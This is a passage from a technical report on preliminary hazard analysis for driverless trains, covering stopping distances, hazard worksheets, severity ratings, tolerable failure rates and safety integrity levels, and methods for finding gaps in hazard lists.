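The analyst can now replace "obstacle detection fails" with a system hazard that a test can confirm or rule out: *perception does not report an obstacle on the train's path before the distance to it falls below the train's stopping distance*. At 160 km/h, with the figures above, the stopping distance is 1,500 metres. An engineer can place a test object on the track, record the train's distance from it at the first report, and mark the result as a pass or a failure. The team also has to define the smallest object that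 counts as an obstacle. The working definition in the European use cases is 50 centimetres, which is demanding because an object that wide at 1,500 metres looks as small as a 1-centimetre object at 30 metres.

If no sensor can do this, it is better to find out before ordering any, so that the team can change something else, such as the train's speed. With the same delay and braking rate, a train can stop within 800 metres from about 115 km/h, and within 400 metres from about 80 km/h. Whether a speed is too high therefore depends on how late the report comes, and vice versa. The two hazards need a shared limit, or one supplier may design for a speed of 160 km/h while another designs for a detection distance of 800 metres.

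Railways do not have to slow every train until it can stop within view. On many curves, a human driver at 160 km/h cannot see 1,500 metres ahead either, and the railway relies on signals and fences. But for each stretch of line, the team should decide whether to rely on these or slow the train, and record any risk left by the sensors' limited range.

The calculation also shows the danger of waiting to brake. If the automated driver waits another 5 seconds to be sure that the obstacle is real, the train travels a further 222 metres at 160 km/h. If the obstacle was reported at 1,500 metres, the train would then hit it at about 63 km/h. Müller and Schmidt likewise noted that a train's long braking distance usually leaves no time to wait until the intentions of people near the track become clear. At 160 km/h, a train covers 1,500 metres in about 34 seconds, so a decision to stop for someone on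 a platform would have to depend on where that person might be half a minute later.

The limit of 1,500 metres works for obstacles that are already on the track and do not move. Two trains approaching each other, each travelling at 160 km/h, need about 3,000 metres between them, even if both brake at the right moment. A downhill slope of about 1% would reduce the braking rate to roughly 0.6 m/s² and increase the stopping distance to about 1,735 metres.

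The analyst needs a different limit for a car that drives around a crossing gate 400 metres ahead, because the car was not there when the train was 1,500 metres away. Even if the car were reported immediately, the train would hit it at 141 km/h. For sudden obstacles, the analyst can limit the time between the obstacle's arrival and the report. This reduces the collision speed but seldom prevents the collision, so most of the protection has to come from the crossing itself.

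### The worksheet

Railway analysts usually record the result in a worksheet. Guenab and colleagues gave it these columns:

- *Operating mode*: the circumstances in which the entry applies. They gave the example of a requirement to keep platform doors closed, which is pointless for a metro train between stations. An analyst can leave this column empty if the mode makes no difference.
- *Dangerous entity*: the part of the system where the scenario starts.
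- *Feared event*: the event affecting that part or its function that leads to the dangerous situation. In the terms used here, this is the system hazard.
- *Dangerous situation*: the undesirable state that follows.
- *Event causing a potential accident*: a further event that turns the situation into an accident.
- *Potential accident*: the collision or near miss.
- *Damage*, *severity* and *frequency*: the harm and its rating.
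- *Measures*: what reduces the risk and who is responsible for it.

The further event is the column that analysts are most likely to skip, but it shows where the accident can still be prevented. At Eschede, the train ran on a broken wheel until the further event, which was reaching the turnout. Some scenarios have no further event, and Guenab and colleagues called these scenarios of order 1. For example, a train that cannot stop before a buffer stop will hit it, whatever anyone else does. Longer chains may need several further-event columns.

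A condition can have the same role as an event. In an example from Foreste and colleagues, a train at a platform without its holding brake applied rolls only if the track is not flat. They counted physical conditions such as flat track as barriers, alongside technical equipment and human intervention.

These columns, like the separate steps in the IEC analysis of driverless metros, make it easier to see when several hazards lead to the same situation and could share a barrier.

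The worksheet below shows the collision analysis. It leaves out damage, severity and frequency, which the team fills in when it rates the hazards. The measures are first ideas for discussion.

| No. | Operating mode | Dangerous entity | Feared event (system hazard) | Dangerous situation | Further event | Potential accident | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full Supervision | Driving module | Brakes too late or too gently for a stop signal or the end of the movement authority | Train beyond its movement authority | Another train is on that stretch or reaches it | Hits another train from behind, head-on or from the side | Independent braking by train protection |
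| 2 | Arrival at a terminus | Driving module | Brakes too late or too gently for the end of the track | Train unable to stop within the clear distance | None | Hits a buffer stop | Train protection; low approach speed |
| 3 | On Sight or poor visibility | Driving module | Sets the permitted speed too high for the view ahead | Train unable to stop within the clear distance | None if the obstacle is stationary | Hits a train, vehicle or object | Speed limit that train protection enforces |
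| 4 | All | Perception | Does not report an obstacle before the train is within its stopping distance | Train unable to stop within the clear distance | Vehicle or person does not move away | Hits a vehicle, object or person | Fences; crossing barriers; lower line speed |
| 5 | All | Processing module | Receives an obstacle report but requests no braking, or requests it too late for full braking within 2 s | Train unable to stop within the clear distance | Vehicle or person does not move away | Hits a vehicle, object or person | Independent check that braking follows a report |
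| 6 | Restart after an obstacle | Processing module | Releases the stop while the obstacle is still there | Train moving towards a nearby obstacle | Nobody stops the train again | Hits a vehicle, object or person | Very low restart speed; clear view for the control centre |
| 7 | Starting or reversing | Driving or processing module | Moves the train in the wrong direction or lets it roll back | Train moving the wrong way | A train or person is behind it | Hits a train, person or buffer stop | Roll-away protection |
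| 8 | All | Processing module | Does not sound the horn for a person on the track | Person unaware of the approaching train | Person stays on the track | Hits a person | Horn test; training for track workers |
| 9 | All | Processing module | Keeps the train running after a sign of serious damage | Damaged train travelling at speed | Train reaches a turnout | Derails and hits a bridge support | Detectors for damage and overheated axles |
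| 10 | Fire or passenger alarm | Processing module | Stops the train where passengers cannot stay aboard or leave safely | Passengers on or beside the next track | Another train approaches | Other train hits a person | Run on to a safe place; stop trains on the next track |

Rows 2 to 5 lead to the same dangerous situation but need different measures. Train protection may help in rows 2 and 3, but not in row 4, because it has no information about the obstacle. A lower line speed helps in all four rows.

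### When to stop and how to word a hazard

One can ask "why?" again after each answer in the analysis. If perception did not report the tree, for example, the camera may have been dirty, the software may have taken the tree for a shadow, or a cable may have failed. These answers are useful, but they depend on a design that does not exist yet. The preliminary analysis should stop at the missing report, because that is the last event an observer can see at the module's boundary without knowing what is inside. The version Mencke described continues down to components and modules. Mencke compared it to fault tree analysis and questioned whether it was useful at the initial design stage.

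The analyst can also stop too early. A supplier cannot work out what to do from "collision with an obstacle", and "train fails to respond to danger" is only slightly better. A good place to stop is where one team can accept responsibility for the hazard and write a requirement against it. If the work would be split between two teams, the analyst should go down one more step, as with the obstacle report and the braking request.

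The wording of a hazard should not name a technology. An entry such as "camera fails to detect a fallen tree" appears obsolete if the designers later choose radar, although the danger remains. It also does not cover a case where the camera detects the tree but the message never leaves the computer, and the train hits the tree. "Obstacle not reported before the train is within its stopping distance" covers both cases.

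One way to check a hazard statement is to ask whether it would still make sense if a person did the job. "Fails to report an obstacle in time" passes because it could describe a human lookout, but "classification error in a neural network" does not. Wording that passes also lets the team compare the automated driver with the human it replaces.

A complete entry specifies which part of the system acts, what it does or does not do, under what conditions, and beyond what limit. If the team doesn't know the limit yet, it can use a placeholder, such as "within [x] seconds". This is better than words like "promptly" or "adequate", which people can agree to while meaning different things.

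### Errors that make a hazard list hard to use

The list published by Foreste and colleagues is valuable because it shows real entries by several companies. It also has problems that are common in such lists. Some of these problems result from the team's bottom-up method.

One entry reads "Wrong MP sent to train leads to collision with another train", where MP stands for mission profile, the data that specify what a train has to do. The entry gives a cause and an accident but omits the steps between them. A wrong mission profile does not give a train permission to enter an occupied stretch of line, and train protection should still stop the train at the end of its movement authority. Without the missing steps, the analyst cannot tell how the collision happens or which barriers would help.

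The rest of the analysis makes the entry harder to interpret. It links the hazard to the function that decides which of several coupled units is in charge, and gives that function one of the strictest targets in the report. Yet the results table lists "No impact" for the function that acquires the mission profile. There may be a good explanation, perhaps in how coupled units share their missions, but a reader cannot work it out from the entry. Dividing the entry between the worksheet's columns would have shown that it was missing.

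Other entries are causes rather than hazards. "Wrong selection of the Virtual cab" describes a choice inside the software, presumably about which end of the train counts as the front. An error in that choice could make the train move the wrong way, which the list already includes as a separate hazard. If both are listed, two teams could analyse the same danger without realising it and set different targets for it.

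The same problem can arise when several companies word a hazard differently. The list contains "Wrong or Missing application of Safe reaction", "Absence / lack of reaction in case of incident / danger" and "No reaction or reaction with delay in case of incident / danger". These come from three companies and apply to functions as different as sounding the horn, managing slippery rails and acquiring route data. None of them specifies the incident or the reaction, so it is impossible to tell whether they are three hazards or one.

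The table shows how an analyst might rewrite some of these entries. These versions are suggestions that depend on assumptions the designers would have to confirm.

| Original entry | Problem | Possible system hazard |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong MP sent to train leads to collision with another train" | Joins a cause to an accident | Train starts a movement intended for another train |
| "Wrong selection of the Virtual cab" | Describes a cause inside the system | Train moves more than [x] metres in the wrong direction |
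| "Absence / lack of reaction in case of incident / danger" | Does not name the incident or the reaction | Automated driver receives an obstacle report and requests no braking within [x] seconds |

The Federal Railroad Administration uses "hazard" even more loosely. Its list of hazards includes collisions such as "locomotive to automobile", which are accidents in the terms used here. This causes no trouble in its own guide, which is about collisions, but it would if a supplier copied the list into a hazard log and tried to set a failure rate for each line. A supplier can control how often its equipment fails to request braking, but not how often cars stop on level crossings.

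Stopping the train can be dangerous, and overlooking this is a more serious error. In a train with a driver, a passenger alarm sounds in the cab. If the driver does not acknowledge it within 10 seconds, the train brakes, but the driver can override the braking or start the train again. Foreste and colleagues considered what would happen without a driver. The alarm could go to the control centre, but the train might be somewhere without a reliable connection. If the train braked because nobody answered, it could stop in a tunnel or with a fire on board.

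They proposed that a train with a fire should continue to a station or rescue point, where passengers can get out, and that trains travelling in the opposite direction should stop. This makes the ability to keep moving a safety function, because a driving module failure that would normally cause only a delay could trap passengers in a burning train. The proposal also explains row 10 of the worksheet, where an emergency stop leads to another train colliding with a passenger who has got out.

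Brakes can create hazards in less obvious ways. Foreste and colleagues noted that the automated driver might apply power while the holding brake is on, which overheats the brakes and leaves the train less able to stop. They considered emergency braking as a barrier against weak normal braking, but were unsure whether it would work if overheated brake pads were the cause. Too much sand on the rails can disturb switches and the track circuits that signals depend on.

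The Federal Railroad Administration advised railways to make sure that a measure does not create a safety problem elsewhere in the operation. To check this, the analyst can ask, for each entry in the measures column, what would happen if the automated driver took that action at the wrong time or in the wrong place. If the result would be another dangerous situation, that situation needs its own row.

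## Rating the hazards and setting requirements

A supplier needs to know how much effort to put into preventing each hazard in the collision worksheet. The team works this out from how severe the accident would be and what else could stop the hazard from causing it. The result is a limit on how often each function may fail dangerously and a list of conditions that other equipment and staff have to meet.

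### How a hazard gets its severity

A system hazard does no harm by itself. If the automated driver brakes too late and the line ahead is empty, the train just stops in the wrong place. The hazard therefore takes its severity from the accident it can lead to. Foreste and colleagues linked each hazard to a type of accident and used four severity classes:

| Severity | Consequences for people |
|---|---|
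| Catastrophic | Affects many people and kills several |
| Critical | Affects very few people and kills at least one |
| Marginal | Severe or minor injuries, but no possibility of death |
| Insignificant | Possibly a minor injury |

They classed collisions and derailments involving passenger trains as catastrophic. Jovicic (2017), in *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)*, written for the EU's rail agency, made a finer distinction based on how much of the train is affected. When two trains collide at high speed, people throughout both trains are at risk, so the accident is catastrophic. A slow collision with an obstacle may affect only the front of the train, and therefore only "a very small number of people", which makes it critical. Jovicic suggested that this phrase typically means no more than five people, and probably no more than three.

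People outside the train also count towards the severity rating. A driverless freight train may have nobody aboard, but if it runs into the back of a passenger train, the accident is still catastrophic.

One hazard can lead to different accidents, and the team should rate it by the most severe credible outcome, not the worst one imaginable. In row 4 of the worksheet, perception does not report an obstacle in time. The obstacle might be one person or a large tree that derails a full train. In the earlier example, the train hit the tree at 113 km/h. A derailment with several deaths is credible at that speed, so row 4 is catastrophic. Row 8, the missing horn signal, is critical if it endangers one person on the track.

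A team may also argue that many people are at risk but the train is moving too slowly to kill several of them. Jovicic allows the critical class in such cases if the team records its reasons in the hazard log and an independent assessor checks them. The record is important because someone may want to raise the speed years later.

Sources disagree about how to classify a single severe injury. It is critical in the table that Guenab and colleagues took from the 1999 edition of EN 50126, but Foreste and colleagues class it as marginal. Jovicic argues that nobody can know before an accident whether a severe injury will be fatal, so the analyst can only ask whether the person could die. This supports the stricter class. A person hit by a train could die, so the marginal class is of little use for collisions.

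### Three ways to accept a risk

The EU method allows three approaches: following a code of practice that fully controls the hazard, comparing the new system with a similar reference system already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly and comparing it with a criterion.

Jovicic stressed that the regulation does not rank these options. The organisation proposing the change chooses one or combines several, and the independent assessor may not impose a choice. If a code of practice or a reference system is enough, the team does not also have to estimate the risk explicitly. Foreste and colleagues tried the options in the order above and had to estimate most risks explicitly.

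An explicit estimate of frequency can use words or numbers. Guenab and colleagues listed six frequency categories, from "frequent" to "incredible", that a team can combine with the severity class. Words are convenient when there is no data, but two companies may mean different things by "remote". Foreste and colleagues used numbers instead.

### From severity to a failure rate

The *tolerable functional failure rate* (TFFR) is the highest number of dangerous failures per hour that the team accepts for a function. The starting values come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015). It requires catastrophic failures to be "highly improbable", meaning at most one in a billion operating hours (1E-9 per hour), and critical failures to be "improbable", meaning at most one in ten million (1E-7 per hour).

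A fleet of 500 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, accumulates 2.5 million operating hours a year. At a rate of 1E-9 per hour, a function would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet once every 400 years on average. At 1E-7, it would do so every four years.

Foreste and colleagues added their own starting values of 1E-6 for marginal accidents and 1E-5 for insignificant ones. The EU values do not cover failures that can injure people but not kill them, so a project team has to justify any figure it chooses for such failures.

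The TFFR determines the *safety integrity level* (SIL), a class from 1 to 4 that fixes how strictly engineers have to develop the function. Below SIL 1 is Basic Integrity, the least demanding and cheapest class. Foreste and colleagues used these ranges:

| TFFR per hour | Class | Severity that starts here |
|---|---|---|
| 1E-9 to below 1E-8 | SIL 4 | Catastrophic |
| 1E-8 to below 1E-7 | SIL 3 | None |
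| 1E-7 to below 1E-6 | SIL 2 | Critical |
| 1E-6 to below 1E-5 | SIL 1 | Marginal |
| 1E-5 or above | Basic Integrity | Insignificant |

The SIL is necessary because a failure rate covers only some failures. According to Jovicic, the EU targets apply to random hardware failures, such as a chip that burns out. A software error is systematic, meaning it produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur. Engineers can't predict the rate of such errors, so they rely on a strict development process to avoid them. Whether evidence can show that a learned component meets a TFFR is a separate question.

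The targets also do not apply to people. The European Commission chose the term "harmonised design targets" to distinguish them from limits on operational risk or on the risk of the whole railway. The risk assessment process is wider and covers technical, operational and organisational changes, according to the European Union Agency for Railways in *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*. Removing the driver involves all three. When an employee in the control centre takes over the decision to restart a train, the team can set a TFFR for the equipment that shows the obstacle, but not for the employee. The team has to justify that part of the change in another way, for example through training, staffing and trials.

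### What barriers are worth

The EU targets apply directly when a failure leads straight to an accident. If a barrier could still prevent the accident, the team can use the target as a starting point and accept a higher failure rate for the function. Foreste and colleagues distinguished technical, human and physical barriers and calculated the benefit of each type differently in their hazard log.

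*Technical barriers* are safety functions of other systems, such as train protection or the train control and monitoring system, which manages equipment like doors and traction. Their value depends on how often they fail and how often somebody inspects them, because a barrier can be broken for weeks before anybody needs it. A common approximation is:

chance that the barrier is broken when needed = failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

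A brake monitor that fails once in 10,000 hours and is tested every 200 hours is broken about 1% of the time, so it reduces the risk a hundredfold. If staff test it only every 2,000 hours, it is broken about 10% of the time and reduces the risk only tenfold. The daily horn test that Foreste and colleagues assumed is important for the same reason.

*Human barriers* rely on someone acting correctly. How much credit such a barrier gets in the hazard log depends on the task, the working conditions and the person's stress. For example, passengers who notice a fire can raise the alarm, but the team wanted to count this only if the task was intuitive, with clear rules and good training. They thought that would require clear pictograms, sufficient guidance and a good safety culture.

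A *physical barrier* is a condition without which the accident can't happen, and the team estimates how often it holds. If a train can roll away only on a slope and a tenth of its stops are on slopes, the risk falls tenfold.

All these figures assume that the barrier is independent, meaning that it is no more likely to fail when the function has failed. Foreste and colleagues required barriers to be fully independent of the three modules they analysed, but acknowledged that they had assumed this independence. A list of barriers does not reveal whether two systems share a sensor, a power supply or a database. An employee in the control centre may seem independent of the train's software, but if the employee sees only the picture from the train's own camera, mud on the lens impairs both. Weather can have the same effect. Fog makes it harder for sensors to detect a person on the track and for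 that person to see the train.

### A worked example

Suppose the automated driver is running at high speed and brakes too late to stop before the end of its movement authority. A collision with another train would be catastrophic, so the starting TFFR is 1E-9 per hour. The brake monitor described above stops the train in 99 of 100 such cases. Real train protection is much more reliable, but the lower figure makes the arithmetic easier to follow. In one case in ten, another train is close enough to hit.

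A collision occurs only if the automated driver brakes too late, the monitor is broken and the other train is there:

collision rate = failure rate × 1/100 × 1/10

The collision rate may be at most 1E-9, so the tolerable failure rate is:

TFFR = 1E-9 × 100 × 10 = 1E-6 per hour

With the barriers, the function needs SIL 1 instead of SIL 4. Automated drivers across the fleet of 500 trains could brake too late two or three times a year, and the expected collision rate would still be one in 400 years.

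This result puts requirements on three organisations. The supplier of the driving module must meet a TFFR of 1E-6 and SIL 1. The maintenance company must test the monitor every 200 hours. The railway must ensure that another train is within reach no more than a tenth of the time. If a new timetable doubles that share to a fifth, the TFFR falls to 5E-7 and the function needs SIL 2, even though the train is the same. The hazard log should therefore record each condition and the organisation that has accepted it. The log that Foreste and colleagues used has a column for this.

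### When the barrier shares a sensor

Suppose the driving module and the monitor both calculate the train's position from the same wheel sensor. If the wheel slides on wet rails, it turns too slowly and the sensor underestimates how far the train has travelled. Both systems then place the train further back than it is and brake too late.

If every dangerous failure came from this sensor, the monitor would be useless and only the physical condition would remain. The TFFR would be 1E-9 × 10, or 1E-8 per hour, which requires SIL 3.

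In practice, the sensor may cause only some of the failures. If *s* is the share it causes, the monitor is no help in that share and works 99% of the time in the rest:

TFFR = 1E-9 ÷ (0.1 × (*s* + 0.01 × (1 − *s*)))

| Share of failures caused by the shared sensor | TFFR per hour | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1E-6 | SIL 1 |
| 1% | 5E-7 | SIL 2 |
| 10% | 9E-8 | SIL 3 |
| All | 1E-8 | SIL 3 |

Even a share of 1% halves the tolerable rate. At 10%, a monitor that should reduce the risk a hundredfold reduces it only about ninefold. A more reliable monitor would hardly help, because most of the remaining risk comes from the sensor.

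The obvious solution is to give the monitor its own sensor, preferably one that works differently. Two wheels might slide at the same moment, which would affect both wheel sensors but not a radar that measures speed over the ground. Another option is to keep the shared sensor and set a separate, much stricter limit for it.

### Checking the published values

Foreste and colleagues published a final TFFR for most functions, but not the calculations behind these values. Their annex on risk reduction refers to a separate document on methods. Some of the published material needs checking before another project uses the values.

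The main text starts catastrophic hazards at 1E-9, but in the description of the hazard log, the columns for the final TFFR start at 1E-8, and the difference is not explained. Six functions, including "Emulate action from driver", have a final value of 1E-9. A barrier can only raise the tolerable rate, so these functions cannot have started at 1E-8. The description may come from an older version of the spreadsheet, since several of its column letters do not match either. In that case, 1E-8 would be a leftover label, but only the spreadsheet's formulas could confirm this.

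The difference could affect a design. With a starting value of 1E-8, the worked example would give a TFFR of 1E-5, and the function would need only Basic Integrity.

They also described the final risk factor as the sum of the contributions from all the barriers. This is correct if each contribution is expressed as an exponent of ten. A hundredfold and a tenfold reduction then count as 2 and 1, which add up to 3, or a thousandfold reduction. Adding the factors themselves would give 110, and the worked example would end at SIL 2. Another team should check which version the spreadsheet uses.

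Another problem is that some of the barriers do not exist yet. The team says it considered both existing and proposed barriers when setting the final values. For example, the final value for "Monitor Fire Alarm" is 1E-5, or Basic Integrity. Its listed barriers include existing fire protection standards and the proposed system, described earlier, for taking a burning train to a safe place. If nobody builds that system, the function may need a stricter class. The team asked the designers to confirm that the barriers were feasible, so the values are best read as provisional.

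### Two collision hazards compared

Rows 1 and 4 of the worksheet can both end in a catastrophic collision, but the protection available is very different.

In row 1, the automated driver brakes too late to stop before the end of its movement authority. Train protection has its own information about how far and how fast the train may go, and it can apply the brakes without the driving module. It works everywhere the train is allowed to run without a driver, whatever the reason for the automated driver's mistake. One barrier entry lists a failure rate of 1E-9 per hour for the on-board ETCS equipment.

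Foreste and colleagues required only Basic Integrity for a function if outside barriers completely control its hazard, as ETCS does here when its input data are correct. They applied this rule to "Determine maximum authorised speed", which they marked "No impact" instead of giving it a TFFR. But they gave "Compute Operational Speed and Acceleration" a TFFR of 1E-6, or SIL 1, although its hazard is also a calculated speed that is too high and its listed barrier is also train protection. They did not explain why they rated the two functions differently.

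In row 4, perception does not report an obstacle. To match train protection, a barrier would have to detect the obstacle independently, work along the whole line and be able to stop the train. None of the barriers that Foreste and colleagues listed does this. The closest is prompt braking when perception detects an obstacle, which they listed in the entry for the horn. Braking that depends on perception cannot be a barrier against perception's own failure. It is not a very good barrier for the horn either, because the processing module relies on the same detection to sound the horn and to request braking, and does neither if perception misses a person.

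Other measures help in particular places or for particular obstacles. Fences keep some people and animals off the line, and crossing barriers stop most cars. A detector at a level crossing could warn the train, but only about that crossing. Training and closing the track to trains help protect track workers. The control centre can stop trains if somebody phones to report a fallen tree. A team can give credit for each of these measures on a specific line, but together they leave long stretches where only perception would detect a fallen tree.

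By the estimate mentioned earlier, human drivers avoid only about 28% of collisions in good visibility. This reduces the collision rate by a factor of about 1.4, far less than the hundredfold reduction in the worked example. The driver therefore never supplied most of the missing protection, and railways with drivers have been operating with much of this risk.

A target of 1E-9 for obstacle detection could therefore be much stricter than what railways expected of drivers. According to Jovicic, a project may use a less strict target if it does not need other EU countries to recognise its assessment automatically and can show that the country's existing level of safety is maintained. To use this option for obstacle detection, a team would need good data on how drivers perform, including the collisions they prevent.

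The team can also count the rarity of obstacles as a physical barrier. Suppose, for illustration, that a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours. If the detector fails and the train detects the fault and stops within an hour, the chance of meeting an obstacle in that hour is 1 in 10,000. The TFFR therefore rises from 1E-9 to 1E-5, and the detector needs only Basic Integrity. If the fault stays hidden for 1,000 hours, the chance is about 1 in 10, so the TFFR rises only to 1E-8, which requires SIL 3.

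The requirement thus depends heavily on how quickly the train's self-test finds a broken detector, so the self-test becomes a safety function and needs its own TFFR. This calculation covers only broken detectors, not those that work as designed but miss fallen trees, because those have no fault for the self-test to find.

No published target yet covers the whole chain from detecting an obstacle to braking. Foreste and colleagues excluded perception. In the processing module, the function "Define evaluated reaction depending on incident" has a TFFR of 1E-7, or SIL 2. The function "Define reflexive reaction depending on incident", which presumably covers immediate responses, has no final value and no entry in the hazard list. Three other functions in the module also lack a final value.

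The missing values should be set for whole functions rather than for one module at a time. Jovicic recommended defining a function at the lowest level where its failure could directly cause a death, even if that combines the functions of several pieces of equipment. For a fallen tree, that function is "detect the obstacle and request braking". If perception and processing each had a target of 1E-9, the two together could fail twice as often as the law's target allows.

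### The driving module

The European specification assumes that every function of the Automatic Driving Module needs only Basic Integrity. This would allow the same module to work in GoA2 trains, where a driver can still take over. Foreste and colleagues could not confirm that Basic Integrity is enough without a driver. By their own SIL ranges, seven of the module's 14 functions need something stricter:

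| Function of the driving module | Final TFFR per hour | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Start door opening sequence | 1E-9 | SIL 4 |
| Regulate traction and braking effort | 1E-7 | SIL 2 |
| Request holding brake | 1E-7 | SIL 2 |
| Determine the module's state | 1E-7 | SIL 2 |
| Check departure conditions | 3.3E-7 | SIL 2 |
| Compute operational speed and acceleration | 1E-6 | SIL 1 |
| Respect timing points and optimise consumption | 1E-6 | SIL 1 |

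Train protection covers only some of the driving module's possible failures, so it does not solve this problem. For example, too much traction can damage the connection between vehicles even if the train stays within its speed limit. Train protection also cannot keep a burning train moving to a station. Foreste and colleagues asked whether the driving module should therefore become safety-relevant, or whether the processing module should control traction during a fire.

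They offered three ways to keep the driving module at Basic Integrity, which a project could combine.

One option is to look for existing barriers that nobody has documented. This takes little effort, but such barriers may not exist. When the safety team raised the hazard of excessive traction, the designers replied that train protection can cut traction and that the automated driver receives information about the freight. The safety team asked which system would detect the excessive traction and trigger train protection. They also pointed out that freight information does not help once the automated driver has failed.

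Another option is to add independent barriers, for instance on the vehicle. The team proposed that the train control and monitoring system should check the traction force and react if it is too high or too low. The strict requirements would then apply to that system instead of the automated driver, but every type of train would need the new function.

The remaining option is for the processing module, which has to meet strict requirements anyway, to supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs. It would need to determine independently what the train should be doing. Both modules receive information through the Repository, so wrong route data there could cause the same error in both, and the processing module could fail to detect it. Foreste and colleagues assigned a TFFR of 1E-9 to the Repository functions that acquire the route data and match them to the route, and a project that chose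 this option could not relax those values.

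## Checking the hazard list for gaps

A team cannot tell whether a row is missing from the collision worksheet by reading the ten that are there. An analyst who works down from accidents will miss any hazard that leads only to an accident nobody listed. For example, if the list omits "passenger falls from the train", asking what could cause a collision will not identify a door that opens on the wrong side.

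Working up from functions has the opposite weakness, because the analyst will miss any hazard that no listed function can cause. Foreste and colleagues listed 43 hazards of a driverless train but did not include an undetected obstacle on the line, because they had excluded perception from the functions they studied.

To find what is missing from either list, the team needs to approach the same system by another route and compare the results.

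### Working in both directions

Guenab and colleagues pointed out that the dispute over the direction of a PHA concerns only the step of identifying the hazards, situations and accidents. Rating them and choosing measures involve the same work in either direction.

Either direction is enough by itself only if it starts from a complete list. The designers of a large new system rarely have one, so Guenab and colleagues combined the two directions. *Preliminary Hazard Analysis (PHA)* proposes a similar hybrid, on the grounds that experts have to alternate between the two kinds of reasoning when analysing a complex system.

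The procedure uses three lists: feared events, dangers and potential accidents (in this report's terms, system hazards, dangerous situations and accidents). The analysts start from generic lists, remove scenarios that make no sense for their system and add any they think are missing. They then go through a cycle of five phases.

Suppose a team starts with these deliberately short lists:

- *System hazards*: the automated driver brakes too late for the end of its movement authority; perception reports an obstacle too late; the automated driver stops the train between stations without need.
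- *Dangerous situations*: the train is beyond its movement authority; it is unable to stop within the clear distance; it is moving the wrong way.
- *Accidents*: the train hits another train; it hits a vehicle, object or person on its track; it hits too hard while coupling.

The table shows what one cycle could add.

| Phase | Where the analyst starts | What the analyst looks for | What this adds |
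|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System hazards | Situations they can create | Passengers on the next track after a needless stop |
| 2 | Dangerous situations | Accidents that can follow | Another train hits a passenger |
| 3 | Accidents | The harm they do | Deaths and injuries, for the severity rating |
| 4 | Accidents that no listed situation explains | Situations that could lead to them | Train approaching too fast to couple safely |
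| 5 | Situations that no listed hazard explains | Hazards that could create them | Automated driver selects the wrong direction; automated driver does not slow down enough for coupling |

The team now has five system hazards, five dangerous situations and four accidents, up from three of each. It found the danger of stopping by working forwards and the hazard of coupling too fast by working backwards. Even this short exercise exposed a gap in the ten-row worksheet, which has no row for coupling.

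A second cycle starts from the longer lists. If the automated driver does not slow down enough for coupling, the couplers may fail to engage and the impact may push the standing train away. If the standing train's brakes are off, it could roll along the line with nobody in control. This is a new dangerous situation, so the team needs another cycle. Guenab and colleagues let the team stop when a cycle produces no new situations in phase 1 and no new accidents in phase 2.

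The cycle can also run the other way, starting from accidents. This may suit a team that has a good list of accidents but only a rough idea of the system's functions.

### What the stopping rule does not prove

Guenab and colleagues called their rule the "necessary and sufficient condition to stop analysis". It is a reasonable way to decide when to end a series of meetings, but meeting the condition does not show that the hazard list is complete.

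A team can meet the stopping rule too early. If the starting list had not included the needless stop, phases 1 and 2 of the first cycle would have added nothing, and the team could have stopped after that cycle. But phases 4 and 5 would have just added the coupling hazard, and the team would never have found the runaway train because nobody would have asked what that hazard could lead to. It would be safer to continue until a whole cycle adds nothing in any phase.

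The backward phases also deal only with entries that nothing on the lists explains. In the example, no hazard at first explained a train moving the wrong way, so the analyst looked for one and found "selects the wrong direction". The procedure does not then require anyone to look for another cause. A train that rolls back because it starts uphill with too little power could therefore never be listed. The team can avoid this by looking for further causes of every situation, even those already explained, though this takes longer.

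A third limit, which is harder to remove, is that every phase starts from an entry somebody has already made. If the lists contain no damaged wheel, no damaged train travelling at speed and no derailment into a bridge, the procedure offers no obvious way to find an accident like the one at Eschede. Meeting the rule shows that the three lists fit together and that these analysts can think of no more entries, though other analysts might.

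A team can get a rough idea of how much it has missed by having two groups work separately. Suppose one group finds 30 hazards, the other finds 25, and 20 are on both lists. The second group found two-thirds of the first group's hazards. If it also found two-thirds of all the hazards there are, the total is:

estimated total = 30 × 25 ÷ 20 = 37.5

The groups found 35 different hazards between them, and the overlap between their lists suggests that two or three more are probably missing. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

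The estimate assumes that the groups work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both groups tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. A low estimate is therefore only a weak reason to stop searching, though a high one is still a good reason to continue.

### A bottom-up list in practice

Foreste and colleagues built their bottom-up list by applying five keywords to each output of the 45 functions: *commission* (the function acts when it should not), *omission*, *early*, *late* and *incorrect*. This gives at least 225 questions. They traced each failure's effect on the function, then its module, and finally the train and the railway.

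This is a thorough way to examine the functions on the list, provided that the keywords cover the ways they can fail. The document's main text gives all five keywords, but its description of the hazard log names only omission, incorrect and commission, which leaves out timing. Timing matters because, in the earlier braking example, reporting an obstacle 100 metres late led to a collision at 43 km/h. The published list does include a delayed reaction to danger, so the team seems to have considered at least some late outputs.

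The team treated "too much" as part of *commission* and *early*, but a traction request can come at the right moment and still be too high. They labelled their worked example of such a request "wrong (too much)" instead. Another project would do better to make "too much" and "too little" separate keywords, because collisions depend heavily on the strength of braking and traction.

A reader can also look for gaps by comparing the team's tables, which doesn't require knowing much about trains. The functions "Manage reporting" and "Monitor incidents affecting passengers" both have a TFFR of 1E-7 per hour, which means SIL 2, but the published hazard list contains no hazard for either. The team presumably had hazards in mind when it set these targets, and they may be listed in the full hazard log, which is a separate spreadsheet. "Start splitting", the function for separating coupled trains, has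 neither a published hazard nor a final target.

The larger gaps come from how the project divided its work. Foreste and colleagues, in work package 8.3, left perception to package 8.2 and remote driving to package 8.4, and assumed that package 8.1 would do the top-down analysis. They considered that analysis a complement to their own, because it can find hazards in operations that the specification does not describe, or hazards that do not belong to any single function.

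This division between teams is sensible, since few people are expert in both camera systems and remote driving, but the teams may miss a hazard that involves more than one subsystem. Suppose perception reports an obstacle, the processing module stops the train and a remote driver then takes over. If the report does not reach the driver, the train may set off towards the obstacle. Each team could reasonably expect another to cover this case.

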